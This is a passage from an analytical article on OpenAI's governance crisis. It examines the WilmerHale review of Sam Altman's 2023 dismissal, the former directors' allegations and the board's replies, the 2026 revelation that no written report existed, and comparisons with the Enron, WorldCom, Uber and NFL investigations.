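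The committee listed Brockman's removal from the board among the matters WilmerHale had reviewed and declared its full confidence in him, but it never explained why the directors had removed him or whether they had been right to do so.

### Whether Altman misled the directors

The committee did not write whether the November statement's one accusation against Altman was true. WilmerHale had heard the accusation. On the day the summary appeared, Toner and McCauley disclosed that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

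WilmerHale's finding that removal was not mandatory does not establish that Altman never lied to the board. His defenders can argue that it does, because lying to a board always mandates removal, but the committee did not state that rule and boards don't reliably follow it. Directors sometimes forgive a chief executive who has misled them, because he is valuable or because replacing him would be worse. OpenAI's new board had an unusually strong incentive to forgive Altman after nearly the entire staff had threatened to leave. "Not consistently candid" can also describe half-truths and omissions that fall short of outright lies.

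The silence could have innocent explanations. Musk had sued OpenAI eight days before the summary was published, and releasing more of the lawyers' conclusions would have strengthened the argument that OpenAI had waived privilege. The evidence may also have been mixed. It is harder to determine whether someone was consistently candid over several years than whether he falsified an account, and the lawyers may have declined to reach a conclusion about candor.

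Still, the committee was willing to publish some of WilmerHale's conclusions when they helped the company, including the one about statements to investors. A sentence reporting that Altman had been honest with his directors would have helped OpenAI more than anything else in the summary, and it is hard to see why it would have endangered privilege more than the findings the committee did publish. The most likely explanation for its absence is that the lawyers had not given the committee grounds to write it. Even so, the summary cannot support a finding that Altman lied.

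### The decisions of 8 March

After hearing the findings, the committee recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. By then Altman had been back for 15 weeks. The board expressed its "full confidence" in both men, and Taylor said it had "unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders.

The full board's voting members were Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, unless the directors whose election OpenAI announced that day had already taken their seats, which the company did not specify. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee, had written the recommendation the board received. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman in November but accepted his return within days, under heavy pressure, so his support in March does not show that he had changed his mind about Altman's candour.

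Altman regained the board seat he had given up in the November deal, but Brockman did not regain his. Three outsiders also joined, according to OpenAI (2024). Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician whom Nadella had suggested in November, had once run product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer and had earlier advised President Clinton. Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app. The board now had seven members, of whom only D'Angelo had voted for the dismissal.

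Thezvi complained that none of the three new directors had a technical background in AI or any known opinion on its dangers, which left nobody on the board well equipped to check Altman's technical claims. He conceded that they had no known strong ties to Altman and carried more authority with outsiders than the old directors. Their experience running and advising large organisations would help them supervise a chief executive, but it would help less in judging what he told them about a new model.

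OpenAI also announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy. It did not publish the text of the new rules with the announcement. Tong and Tiwary (2024) noted that the board gave few details of the changes and that Altman was a prolific investor in other companies.

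The board changed its rules on conflicts of interest and on employees who were afraid to speak up, although the committee's published findings mentioned neither problem. The changes may have been routine, since new boards often update a company's policies. But according to the New York Times article, some of the former directors had been concerned about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman had started. If WilmerHale looked into the fund, the committee did not report the result.

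### What Taylor and Altman told reporters

Taylor and Altman held a short video call with reporters that day. According to a Washington Post report quoted by thezvi, they sat side by side against a brick wall while Taylor explained the lawyers' conclusions about Altman. Taylor referred to him as "Mr. Altman" and then joked about the formality.

Taylor went further than the summary in two places. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, he said the review had concluded that the prior board "acted in good faith". The summary does not use that phrase, although it is a fair reading of the finding about what the directors believed. The phrase also has legal weight, because American law gives directors who act in good faith considerable protection from personal liability. Taylor also described a breakdown in trust between the board and "Sam and Greg", whereas the committee had written only of a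 breakdown with Altman.

Asked how OpenAI would change, Taylor pointed to the hotline and the new committee on mission and strategy. He told reporters that the board would keep expanding and was "not done enhancing the governance of this organization", Axios reported.

Altman said he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for "such a thorough investigation". He complained about "people with an agenda" who had leaked information to harm the company. He hoped to keep working with Sutskever but would not say what position Sutskever now held at OpenAI.

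Altman also apologised in a post on X, writing that he had believed a former board member "was harming OpenAI through some of their actions" and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He did not name the person, but Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed to his falling-out with Toner. Thezvi took the apology as a sign that this quarrel had played an important part in the firing. Altman did not say that, but he had disclosed an episode with a director that he regretted, while the committee had mentioned no episodes at all.

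### "Cleared"

Several news outlets reported a stronger verdict than the committee had published. Semafor wrote that an investigation into Altman's conduct had "found no wrongdoing". Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, said the board had concluded that his removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut quoted the sentence about conduct correctly but then wrote that the review had found that the board should not have fired him. None of this follows from "did not mandate removal", because conduct can be wrong, and can even warrant dismissal, without requiring it.

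Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reported in its opening sentence that Altman had been cleared of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", but its headline left out that condition. Even thezvi, who thought the investigation "probably was not real", began his post by writing that it had found no wrongdoing anywhere.

The Washington Post similarly turned the list of motives into a statement that WilmerHale "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or what OpenAI had told investors. The Post also paraphrased Taylor as saying on the call that the firm had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing. If that paraphrase is accurate, reporters got the stronger claim from OpenAI's chair and had some excuse for printing it.

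Some coverage written on the same deadline was more careful. Tong and Tiwary mostly quoted the committee's own words, and Law360's *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board* reported that Altman's conduct "didn't require his removal", which is what the committee had written. But Law360's headline mentioned a "WilmerHale Report", and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report", although the committee had mentioned only briefings.

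## The former directors' objections and the new board's reply, 2024

Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement on the day the summary came out, repeating what they had told WilmerHale about deception and resistance to oversight. According to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press, Toner and McCauley also hoped the new directors would hold OpenAI "accountable to the mission". They did not name Altman or any incident, so readers could tell that the lawyers had heard a serious charge but not what it was.

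Toner had kept quiet during the review, as she had been advised to, and gave details only at the end of May 2024. On Sunday 26 May The Economist published an article by her and McCauley, and on Tuesday a podcast released an interview she had recorded a few weeks earlier. Taylor responded to the podcast the same day, and Altman responded on Wednesday. On Thursday Taylor and Summers replied to the article, also in The Economist.

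### Toner's allegations

The TED AI Show's podcast interview *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) covered the firing for about eight of its 40 minutes. Toner said that Altman had for years made the directors' job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave four examples and said there were others she could not share.

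Toner accused Altman of both withholding information and lying, but did not always make clear which accusation an example supported. Thezvi asked for clarification afterwards and reported in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* that Altman had withheld information about the launch of ChatGPT and about a venture fund, but had not lied about either. Her other two examples, about safety processes and her own seat on the board, involve false statements Altman allegedly made to directors.

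### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said the directors had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

Altman did not deny this when an interviewer asked him about her remarks. He said the launch had been low-key, OpenAI had not expected what followed, and he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project and used GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months.

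Evidence from the time supports the new board's account of how little OpenAI expected from ChatGPT. In his launch post, which the software developer Simon Willison reprinted on his weblog, Altman called it "very much a research release". The Atlantic reported that some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the company, rejected the comparison with GPT-3.5 in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He pointed out that GPT-3.5 was a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a consumer product that imitated human conversation. He thought the directors should have known ChatGPT was coming.

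The directors probably should have been told about ChatGPT's launch in advance, but the fact that they weren't is weak evidence that Altman was dishonest. The evidence would be much stronger if they had asked him to tell them about launches and he had ignored them, but Toner did not say that they had asked.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young companies with money from Microsoft and other OpenAI partners. Toner said Altman never told the directors that he owned the fund, even though he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

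This mattered because OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial interest. Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. If both had a stake and Altman counted as a third, half of the six-member board would have had a financial interest, which would have broken the rule.

OpenAI had explained the arrangement in February 2024, before Toner's interview. It said it had wanted to start the fund quickly, that the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name", and that this was always meant to be temporary. It also said Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership that spring.

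OpenAI's explanation of why Altman owned the fund is possible, since a person can own a fund on paper without any claim to its profits. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical forum post that examines her claims one by one, adds that OpenAI gave this account during the SEC's investigation, when a false statement would have been risky. But OpenAI did not explain why Altman had not told the directors that he owned the fund.

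The post's author also looked for a public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI, and found none. The closest was his narrower answer to a senator in May 2023 that he had "no equity in OpenAI". Toner may have been describing what Altman told the directors in private.

### Safety processes

Toner's third example was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, they could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She did not name a process or give a date.

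This is potentially the most serious of the four claims, because the directors' main task was to keep the company to its mission and they could not inspect its safety work themselves. It is also the least detailed. OpenAI did not answer it specifically. The closest Taylor came in his statement to the podcast was to cite WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives.

Farrow described a possible instance in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. He wrote that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, but that when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If this account is right, the panel's records would show whether Altman's statement was false, but not whether he knew it was.

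### Toner's seat on the board

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed to compare OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival AI company. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which appeared while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner said the paper's content had nothing to do with his dismissal. She said the problem was that he then "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

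Toner did not specify the lie. The New York Times had reported that Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal gave a milder account, in which some directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with "a misleading perception" of another's view. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview* points out that those sources could have been Toner and McCauley.

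Altman replied on 29 May that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's "recollection of events". He was responding to the interview as a whole and did not address what he had told anyone about McCauley. Newser's *OpenAI Board* reported that in his March apology over a former director he had written "I wish I had done it differently", but regret over how he handled the quarrel does not establish that he lied in it.

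Thezvi considers this the worst allegation and thinks the board had to fire Altman if it is true. He argues that a chief executive who deceives directors to change the board's membership is interfering with the only people who can dismiss him. By the same reasoning, this allegation most needed an independent check.

### The executives and the earlier jobs

Toner also said two executives had told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and did not think he should lead the company to AGI. According to Toner, they used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots that allegedly showed him lying or being manipulative. She said the executives had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

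Toner's description fits the earlier press reports about Murati and Sutskever. Murati had already denied approaching the board, and a lawyer for Sutskever called claims that he had done so "categorically false". Neither denial rules out conversations that the directors started. Former directors later repeated much of her account under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

Toner also said, with less support, that Altman had been fired by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Paul Graham, one of its founders, replied that he and his colleagues had told Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham had already told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word, so Toner could have checked. Some people still consider such an ultimatum a firing.

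She also repeated a report that managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to remove him. The report relied on unnamed sources describing events more than ten years old. Her overstatement about Y Combinator is a reason to be careful with her account, but she knew about Altman's time there and at Loopt only from the press, while her four examples concern OpenAI's board, on which she sat.

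### Toner and McCauley in The Economist

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) used the affair to argue that AI companies in general should not govern themselves. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a model for responsible AI development. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, because a nonprofit with a public mission controlled it, but they concluded that "unfortunately it didn't work."

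The former directors concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start developing regulation immediately. They also stood by their decision to dismiss Altman.

The former directors complained that OpenAI had given "few specifics" to justify the review's conclusion and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. They had asked for the inquiry and given evidence to it, and six months later they still assumed that a written report existed.

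They also thought that events since their departure were a bad sign. Altman was back on the board, and senior people working on safety were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, had both resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, described another revelation from the same weeks, that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing employees with losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. The clause helps explain why few former employees had supported the directors in public. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for Altman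 at OpenAI for two years, did support them, writing on X that Altman had lied to him "on various occasions".

The argument about self-governance does not depend on whether Altman lied. The directors used their legal power to dismiss him, but gave way within days because employees threatened to leave and had job offers from Microsoft. Much of that pressure was commercial. But the directors may instead have lost because they never explained themselves. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* similarly argues that every board's power to fire a chief executive depends on persuading the people the company can't do without. One poorly prepared dismissal is too little evidence to settle which explanation is right, but it does show that legal control was not enough.

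### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Taylor and Summers wrote that they "do not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI. They said that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review, and that Toner and McCauley had both given it "ample input", which the committee had "carefully considered" before reaching its judgements. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues the review had "thoroughly examined".

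They added that they had dealt with the company almost every day for six months, and that in that time Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them and had treated his managers as colleagues.

This is a serious argument. Toner was one party to a bitter dispute, and Altman had allegedly tried to push her off the board. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dispute. They had heard her account, and their lawyers could compare it with the documents and with what other witnesses remembered. They also had a strong reason to judge correctly, because they would have been blamed for keeping Altman after a warning if he had gone on to deceive them. Outsiders often have good reason to trust people in that position over one of the parties.

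The two sides partly agreed on regulation. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported that the new board agreed that AI needed effective regulation and said the company had discussed it with governments. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers also pointed to a new safety committee and to voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House. Board members would lead the committee, so it was a form of self-governance, which Toner and McCauley had just argued could not be relied on.

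### Whether the reply met the charge

In both of its replies, the new board relied on WilmerHale's finding that a list of concerns, beginning with product safety, had not motivated the directors. Taylor gave the list in a statement, which Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* printed in full, and then noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Taylor and Summers also quoted the list in The Economist.

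Marcus called this an attack on a straw man, because the prior board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had never claimed to be acting on an immediate danger. He noted that Taylor and Summers did not use the word "candor" and wrote about trustworthiness only in connection with software. They also left out WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust, which was consistent with Toner's account.

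Marcus is right about the main point. Accusing Altman of lying to the board is different from accusing OpenAI of having an unsafe product, and disproving the second accusation does not disprove the first. Taylor and Summers also overstated the finding when they wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. WilmerHale had found only that product safety was not among the directors' reasons, which leaves open whether there was a safety problem that should have worried them.

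The critics overreached too. Thezvi thought Taylor's statement contradicted almost nothing Toner had said and came "awfully close to a corroboration". Marcus inferred that Altman's actions must have played some part in the breakdown in trust, because OpenAI had not blamed it entirely on the directors' imagination. But a company facing a regulator and a lawsuit has reasons to avoid discussing particular allegations even when they are false.

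Taylor and Summers also had good reason to write about safety. Toner and McCauley had complained about the loss of safety staff, one of Toner's examples concerned safety processes, and much of the public still believed that the directors had fired Altman over a dangerous breakthrough. Taylor and Summers refuted that explanation, though Toner had never given it.

The new board's description of Altman as "highly forthcoming" comes closest to answering the charge of dishonesty, but it concerns a different board and a later period. Altman had just lost his job over a lack of candour and regained it, so he had strong reason to be careful with the new directors. They also might not have noticed if he left something out. Toner had described him as the old board's "main conduit" to the company, and the new board presumably relied on him for much of its information as well. Six months of good experience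 is still some evidence in his favour, since a habit of deceiving colleagues might well have shown itself in that time.

The stronger part of the reply is that the committee had heard the former directors' evidence and kept Altman anyway. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* gives this a lot of weight, arguing that at least five directors had presumably read WilmerHale's report and would have fired Altman if it had described truly egregious behaviour. But there was no report to read, so the directors who joined in March would have depended on whatever the lawyers or the committee told them.

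As in March, Taylor and Summers reported no finding on Altman's honesty. They wrote only that the review had examined the issues. If WilmerHale had checked Toner's four examples and found them false, Taylor and Summers could have said so in one sentence.

### What the former directors had not shown

Toner and McCauley published no documents, though the notes directors had compared about their conversations with Altman and the executives' screenshots would have been useful. They may not have been free to release this material, because former directors still owe their company confidentiality. But readers cannot give much credit to evidence they have never seen. Their complaint that OpenAI had given few specifics was also awkward, because they had given none when they fired Altman.

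The former directors had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry, as WilmerHale found. Toner said Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board if he suspected anything, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Subsequent events made that fear look sensible. It explains why they kept the plan from Altman, but not why they had no written case ready for the staff and Microsoft when they dismissed him.

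This puzzled even sympathetic observers. Thezvi pointed out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak and could have used the time to draft clear statements and get the executives' complaints on the record. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to fire Altman. He believed they owed everyone affected a convincing explanation even if they had been right.

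Toner said that Altman could offer an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single incident, and that the directors lost faith in him only after years of such incidents. He had therefore had a chance to answer some of the complaints separately, but not the accusation that they formed a pattern. Because that accusation depended on the incidents behind it, an inquiry was needed to collect them, check them and discard those with good explanations.

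Toner said that all four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had concluded they could not believe what he told them. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo publicly disputed this at the time, even though Sutskever had apologised for his part in the firing and D'Angelo still sat on the board that was defending Altman. Their silence supports her account of what the four believed in November 2023, but it is much weaker evidence that they were right.

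### What the findings could have settled

Much of the argument in May 2024 was about facts that WilmerHale was able to check. The table lists the evidence the firm could have used and the questions that evidence would have left unanswered.

| Dispute | Evidence WilmerHale could have used | What would have remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of ChatGPT's launch | Board minutes and messages from 2022, including any request for notice of launches | How serious the omission was |
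| Ownership of the Startup Fund | The fund's legal papers, and Altman's statements to the directors about his interests | Whether an owner with no share of the profits counts as independent |
| Accounts of safety processes | What Altman told the board, compared with the company's safety records | Whether he knew that a wrong statement was wrong |
| The effort to remove Toner | Separate interviews with each director, and the notes they compared | Whether he lied or misunderstood, if memories differed |
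| The executives' complaints | The screenshots, and interviews with both executives | Whether his management was bad enough to justify dismissal |

The effort to remove Toner is probably the easiest of these to investigate, because only a handful of people took part in the conversations, which had happened less than two months before WilmerHale started work. The question was whether McCauley had said anything that Altman could have taken as support for removing Toner. A published paragraph on this would have helped outsiders more than the exchange in The Economist.

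No finding could have settled whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because people who accept every fact in Toner's account could still disagree. One might think a board cannot work with a chief executive it does not believe, while another might think the board should first have warned him and set stricter reporting rules. WilmerHale's evidence would not have settled the argument over self-governance either, which depends on how other companies and their boards behave under the same pressure.

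## The disclosure that no written report existed, April 2026

For two years, OpenAI's critics and much of the press assumed that the company was withholding a written report by WilmerHale. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had not shown the report to anyone. Taylor and Summers replied four days later but did not say that no written report existed. In early April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in a New Yorker article about Altman that, according to people involved in the investigation, OpenAI had released no report because nobody had written one. WilmerHale's lawyers had presented their findings orally to Taylor and Summers.

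Farrow and Marantz spent a year and a half on the article and interviewed more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business. Most of those who discussed the review did so anonymously, so readers cannot judge their motives. But Taylor confirmed on the record that no written report existed, saying that, given the oral briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report".

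Farrow told The Verge soon afterwards that many legal experts he had consulted found the lack of a written report extraordinary, and that it had shocked many people at OpenAI. He and Marantz describe a decision not to write one. The trade publication Tech Brew wrote that the investigation "didn't end up producing a written report", which makes the omission sound unplanned.

### Who decided to put nothing in writing

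WilmerHale worked for the Special Committee, but Taylor and Summers also had personal lawyers. A person close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that the decision not to produce a written report was based partly on those lawyers' advice.

Directors in a public fight often hire their own lawyers, and properly so, but a personal lawyer protects the director, whose interests can differ from the company's. OpenAI had reasons to want a written record, such as being able to show regulators why Altman was still in charge. Taylor and Summers faced more risk from one, because anyone who later sued them for keeping Altman could use it to show what they had known.

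The claim about the personal lawyers comes from one unnamed person, who said only that their advice was part of the reason. Summers declined to comment on the record. Taylor neither confirmed nor denied the claim in the answer Farrow and Marantz printed.

The fear of lawsuits was reasonable. By March 2024 the SEC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Musk had sued. Uber had also recently failed to keep a confidential report from an opponent in court. In 2016, when Uber was buying the self-driving truck company Otto, the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg investigated Otto's founders, who had come from Google, and wrote a report. Google's sister company Waymo then sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. In September 2017 a federal appeals court refused to keep the report from Waymo, and Uber settled five months later for shares worth about $245 million. OpenAI would have had a stronger claim to privilege, since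 WilmerHale was a law firm advising its own client, but a cautious lawyer might still have had the Uber case in mind.

However, this is a better reason for not publishing a report than for not writing one, since privilege covers written reports as well as oral ones. The committee could have asked WilmerHale for a ten-page confidential report that future directors could read. Taylor's answer works for himself and Summers, who had heard the lawyers and could question them, but not for a director who joined the following year.

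### What the lawyers were looking for

To six people who were close to the inquiry, it looked as though someone had set it up to keep disclosure low. Some complained that the lawyers did not at first contact important people at the company. One employee complained to Taylor and Summers. He recalled that in his own interview the lawyers cared about the "board drama, and not the history of his integrity", meaning Altman's. He believed the people in charge had wanted all along to acquit Altman. Others were reluctant to share their concerns because they thought the firm was doing too little to keep them anonymous.

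These are nearly the same two complaints, about scope and confidentiality, that the pseudonymous writer had passed on as hearsay in March 2024. Farrow and Marantz's reporting makes them considerably more credible, though the two accounts may share some sources and so may not be independent.

Some of the lawyers involved defended the review as "independent, careful, comprehensive" and said it had "followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor called it "thorough and independent". They were judging their own work, but they also knew far more about it than any single witness. An employee sees only his own interview, and lawyers often ask one person about a narrow set of events because they are asking someone else about the rest. OpenAI had also announced in 2024 that the firm had "evaluated various corporate actions". OpenAI did not name them, but the statement suggests that the firm looked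 beyond the firing.

According to Farrow and Marantz, the inquiry focused much of its attention on looking for clear criminality, and on that basis found that Altman could stay. They concluded that it had apparently not centred on the questions of integrity behind the firing. If they are right, that would explain why the summary went no further than "did not mandate removal".

An inquiry of that kind was unlikely to settle the dispute. Farrow and Marantz read the memos that Sutskever had sent to his fellow directors, which drew on about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents. One memo begins with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "Lying". But the reporters found no single piece of conclusive evidence in the memos. They describe many small incidents, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people, and most readers would consider any one of them minor.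 A lawyer searching this material for a crime would probably find none, whether or not Sutskever was right about Altman's habits.

One of the people close to the inquiry said the lawyers had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to the legend of the boy who could not tell a lie. The remark could mean that the lawyers told the committee Altman had been dishonest, or that they never reached a conclusion on his honesty. Either reading fits the summary, which contains no finding that he had been candid with the board.

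Farrow and Marantz did not report that Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the inquiry they had promised, though the blogger thezvi read their article that way in *OpenAI #16* and called the investigation "mostly fake". Their sources criticised the lawyers' questions and the committee's aims, but none of those quoted described Altman giving instructions about the review. Altman reportedly told two people after the firing that the mere existence of an investigation would make him look guilty, though he denies saying so. That would give him a motive for wanting a narrow inquiry, but it is not evidence that he arranged one.

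### Whether later directors heard the findings

Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined OpenAI's board when the summary of the review came out. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024, followed by the computer scientist Zico Kolter in August and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. All six became responsible for supervising Altman without a written report of the review to read.

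Farrow and Marantz wanted to know whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had heard the findings. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie".

Altman's statement was probably untrue. Farrow told The Verge that it appeared false and that some board members were already saying the briefing should have happened. Their complaints are good evidence that they missed it, but Farrow did not give names or numbers. Altman's statement covered all the later directors, so a single exception would make it wrong. WilmerHale may have briefed some of the people who joined in March 2024 and nobody after that.

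It is harder to say whether he lied. A chief executive should not be in the room when lawyers tell directors what they found out about him, so Altman may not have known directly who attended and may have assumed that the new directors had been through the same process. He also said only that he "believed" it, and Farrow allowed that "perhaps he was misinformed". The unnamed source claimed to know who had been briefed, but nothing in the quotation suggests that the source knew what Altman had been told. But Altman was talking to reporters who were writing about his honesty, and he could have checked with Taylor before he answered.

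Taylor could easily have answered the question, since he attended the briefings and chaired the board that the later directors joined. Farrow and Marantz quote him on the quality of the review and the lack of a report, but not on that question.

The answer also affects how much weight to give the board's unanimous vote of confidence in March 2024. If WilmerHale briefed only Taylor and Summers, D'Angelo and any of the three newcomers who took part voted based on what those two told them. This is common, and Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on a committee's work. But the unanimous vote would then add little to the judgement of the two committee members, whereas outsiders had taken it as the verdict of a whole board that knew the facts.

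Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Some directors also said continuing questions about the review could lead to what one called "a need for another investigation". A second law firm would have to repeat much of the work, with witnesses trying to remember conversations from 2022 and 2023. It could ask WilmerHale for its interview notes, but it would have no statement of which allegations WilmerHale had checked and which it had set aside.

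### Summers's departure and who still holds the findings

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after the release of emails in which he asked the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein for advice about pursuing a romantic relationship with a younger protégée. The emails were unrelated to the review, but his resignation left Taylor as the only director who had sat on the Special Committee.

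Summers still knows what he heard but, like Toner and McCauley, has no right to release it. WilmerHale presumably kept its notes, and OpenAI may have brief minutes. The board's fullest account of what the lawyers concluded about Altman was therefore probably Taylor's memory of conversations in early 2024.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 complicated the position. The Special Committee belonged to the board of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, so the foundation presumably has the right to release the findings. It is supposed to hold the for-profit company to the mission, and knowing what WilmerHale found out about the chief executive would help it do that. But when Farrow and Marantz wrote their article, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so if the foundation questioned the company's directors about the review, largely the same people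 would be on both sides.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, wrote in September that early signs suggested the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so. The campaign acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public. Its criticism concerns the foundation's work in general, not the WilmerHale findings, but a director with few staff relies more on the records of earlier inquiries.

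### How other organisations reported on their leaders

Farrow mentioned two older investigations to The Verge, into the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, because lawyers from WilmerHale's predecessor, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, had worked on both. That firm merged with Hale and Dorr in 2004 to form WilmerHale. Both investigations ended in published reports of hundreds of pages. The table compares them with three later inquiries and with OpenAI's.

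| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Who could be embarrassed | What the investigators wrote | What the public got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2001–02 | A committee of three directors | Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief; other executives; the board | A report of about 200 pages | The report | Hearings in Congress; Fastow went to prison |
| WorldCom, 2002–03 | Three directors appointed after the fraud emerged | Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive; the old board | A report of about 340 pages | The report, ten weeks after its date | Ebbers went to prison |
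| Uber, 2017 | The board | Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, and his managers | Recommendations, based on findings for the directors | 13 pages of recommendations | Kalanick took leave, then resigned |
| Washington football team, 2020–21 | The team, then the National Football League (NFL) | Daniel Snyder, the owner | No report | The league's own statement of its conclusions | A $10 million fine and an inquiry by Congress |
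| Stanford University, 2022–23 | A committee of trustees | Marc Tessier-Lavigne, the president | A report of some 90 pages | The report | Tessier-Lavigne resigned |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Taylor and Summers | Altman; the prior board; the new board if it had chosen wrongly | No report | A summary of about 400 words | Altman rejoined the board |

Enron's committee explained how Fastow had run partnerships that traded with Enron and helped it hide losses, and had made at least $30 million from them. It also criticised the board, but the report attributed those passages to only two of the committee's three members because the third, Herbert Winokur, had been an Enron director for years. WorldCom's report described more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries and likewise blamed the old directors for supervising too little.

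OpenAI's summary looks very thin beside these two cases, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. Enron and WorldCom were bankrupt and had already admitted that their accounts were wrong, and the main suspects had left, so a detailed report could do little further damage to either company. OpenAI was growing fast and raising money, its chief executive was back at work, and nobody had accused him of faking the accounts.

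Uber is a closer comparison, since it was also a private company with a famous founder, Travis Kalanick, in charge. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote publicly about sexual harassment there, and the board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate. The 13 pages that came out, which Farrow and Marantz call a summary, were a list of recommendations without the evidence. But the first recommendation was to take some of Kalanick's responsibilities away from him, so readers could tell what the investigators thought of how he ran the company. OpenAI's summary contains findings but gives no comparable idea of what WilmerHale thought of Altman.

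### The Washington football team

The inquiry most like OpenAI's was into Washington's football team. In 2020 The Washington Post reported that women working for the team had suffered years of sexual harassment. The team hired Beth Wilkinson, a former federal prosecutor, whose firm agreed in its engagement letter to produce a written report. The NFL then took over the inquiry and had her deliver her findings orally. Roger Goodell, the league's commissioner, said this protected witnesses who had spoken in confidence. His argument is serious, since colleagues can often recognise an unnamed witness from the details of a complaint. But many of the former employees who had talked to Wilkinson wanted the findings made public, and an editor could have removed their names.

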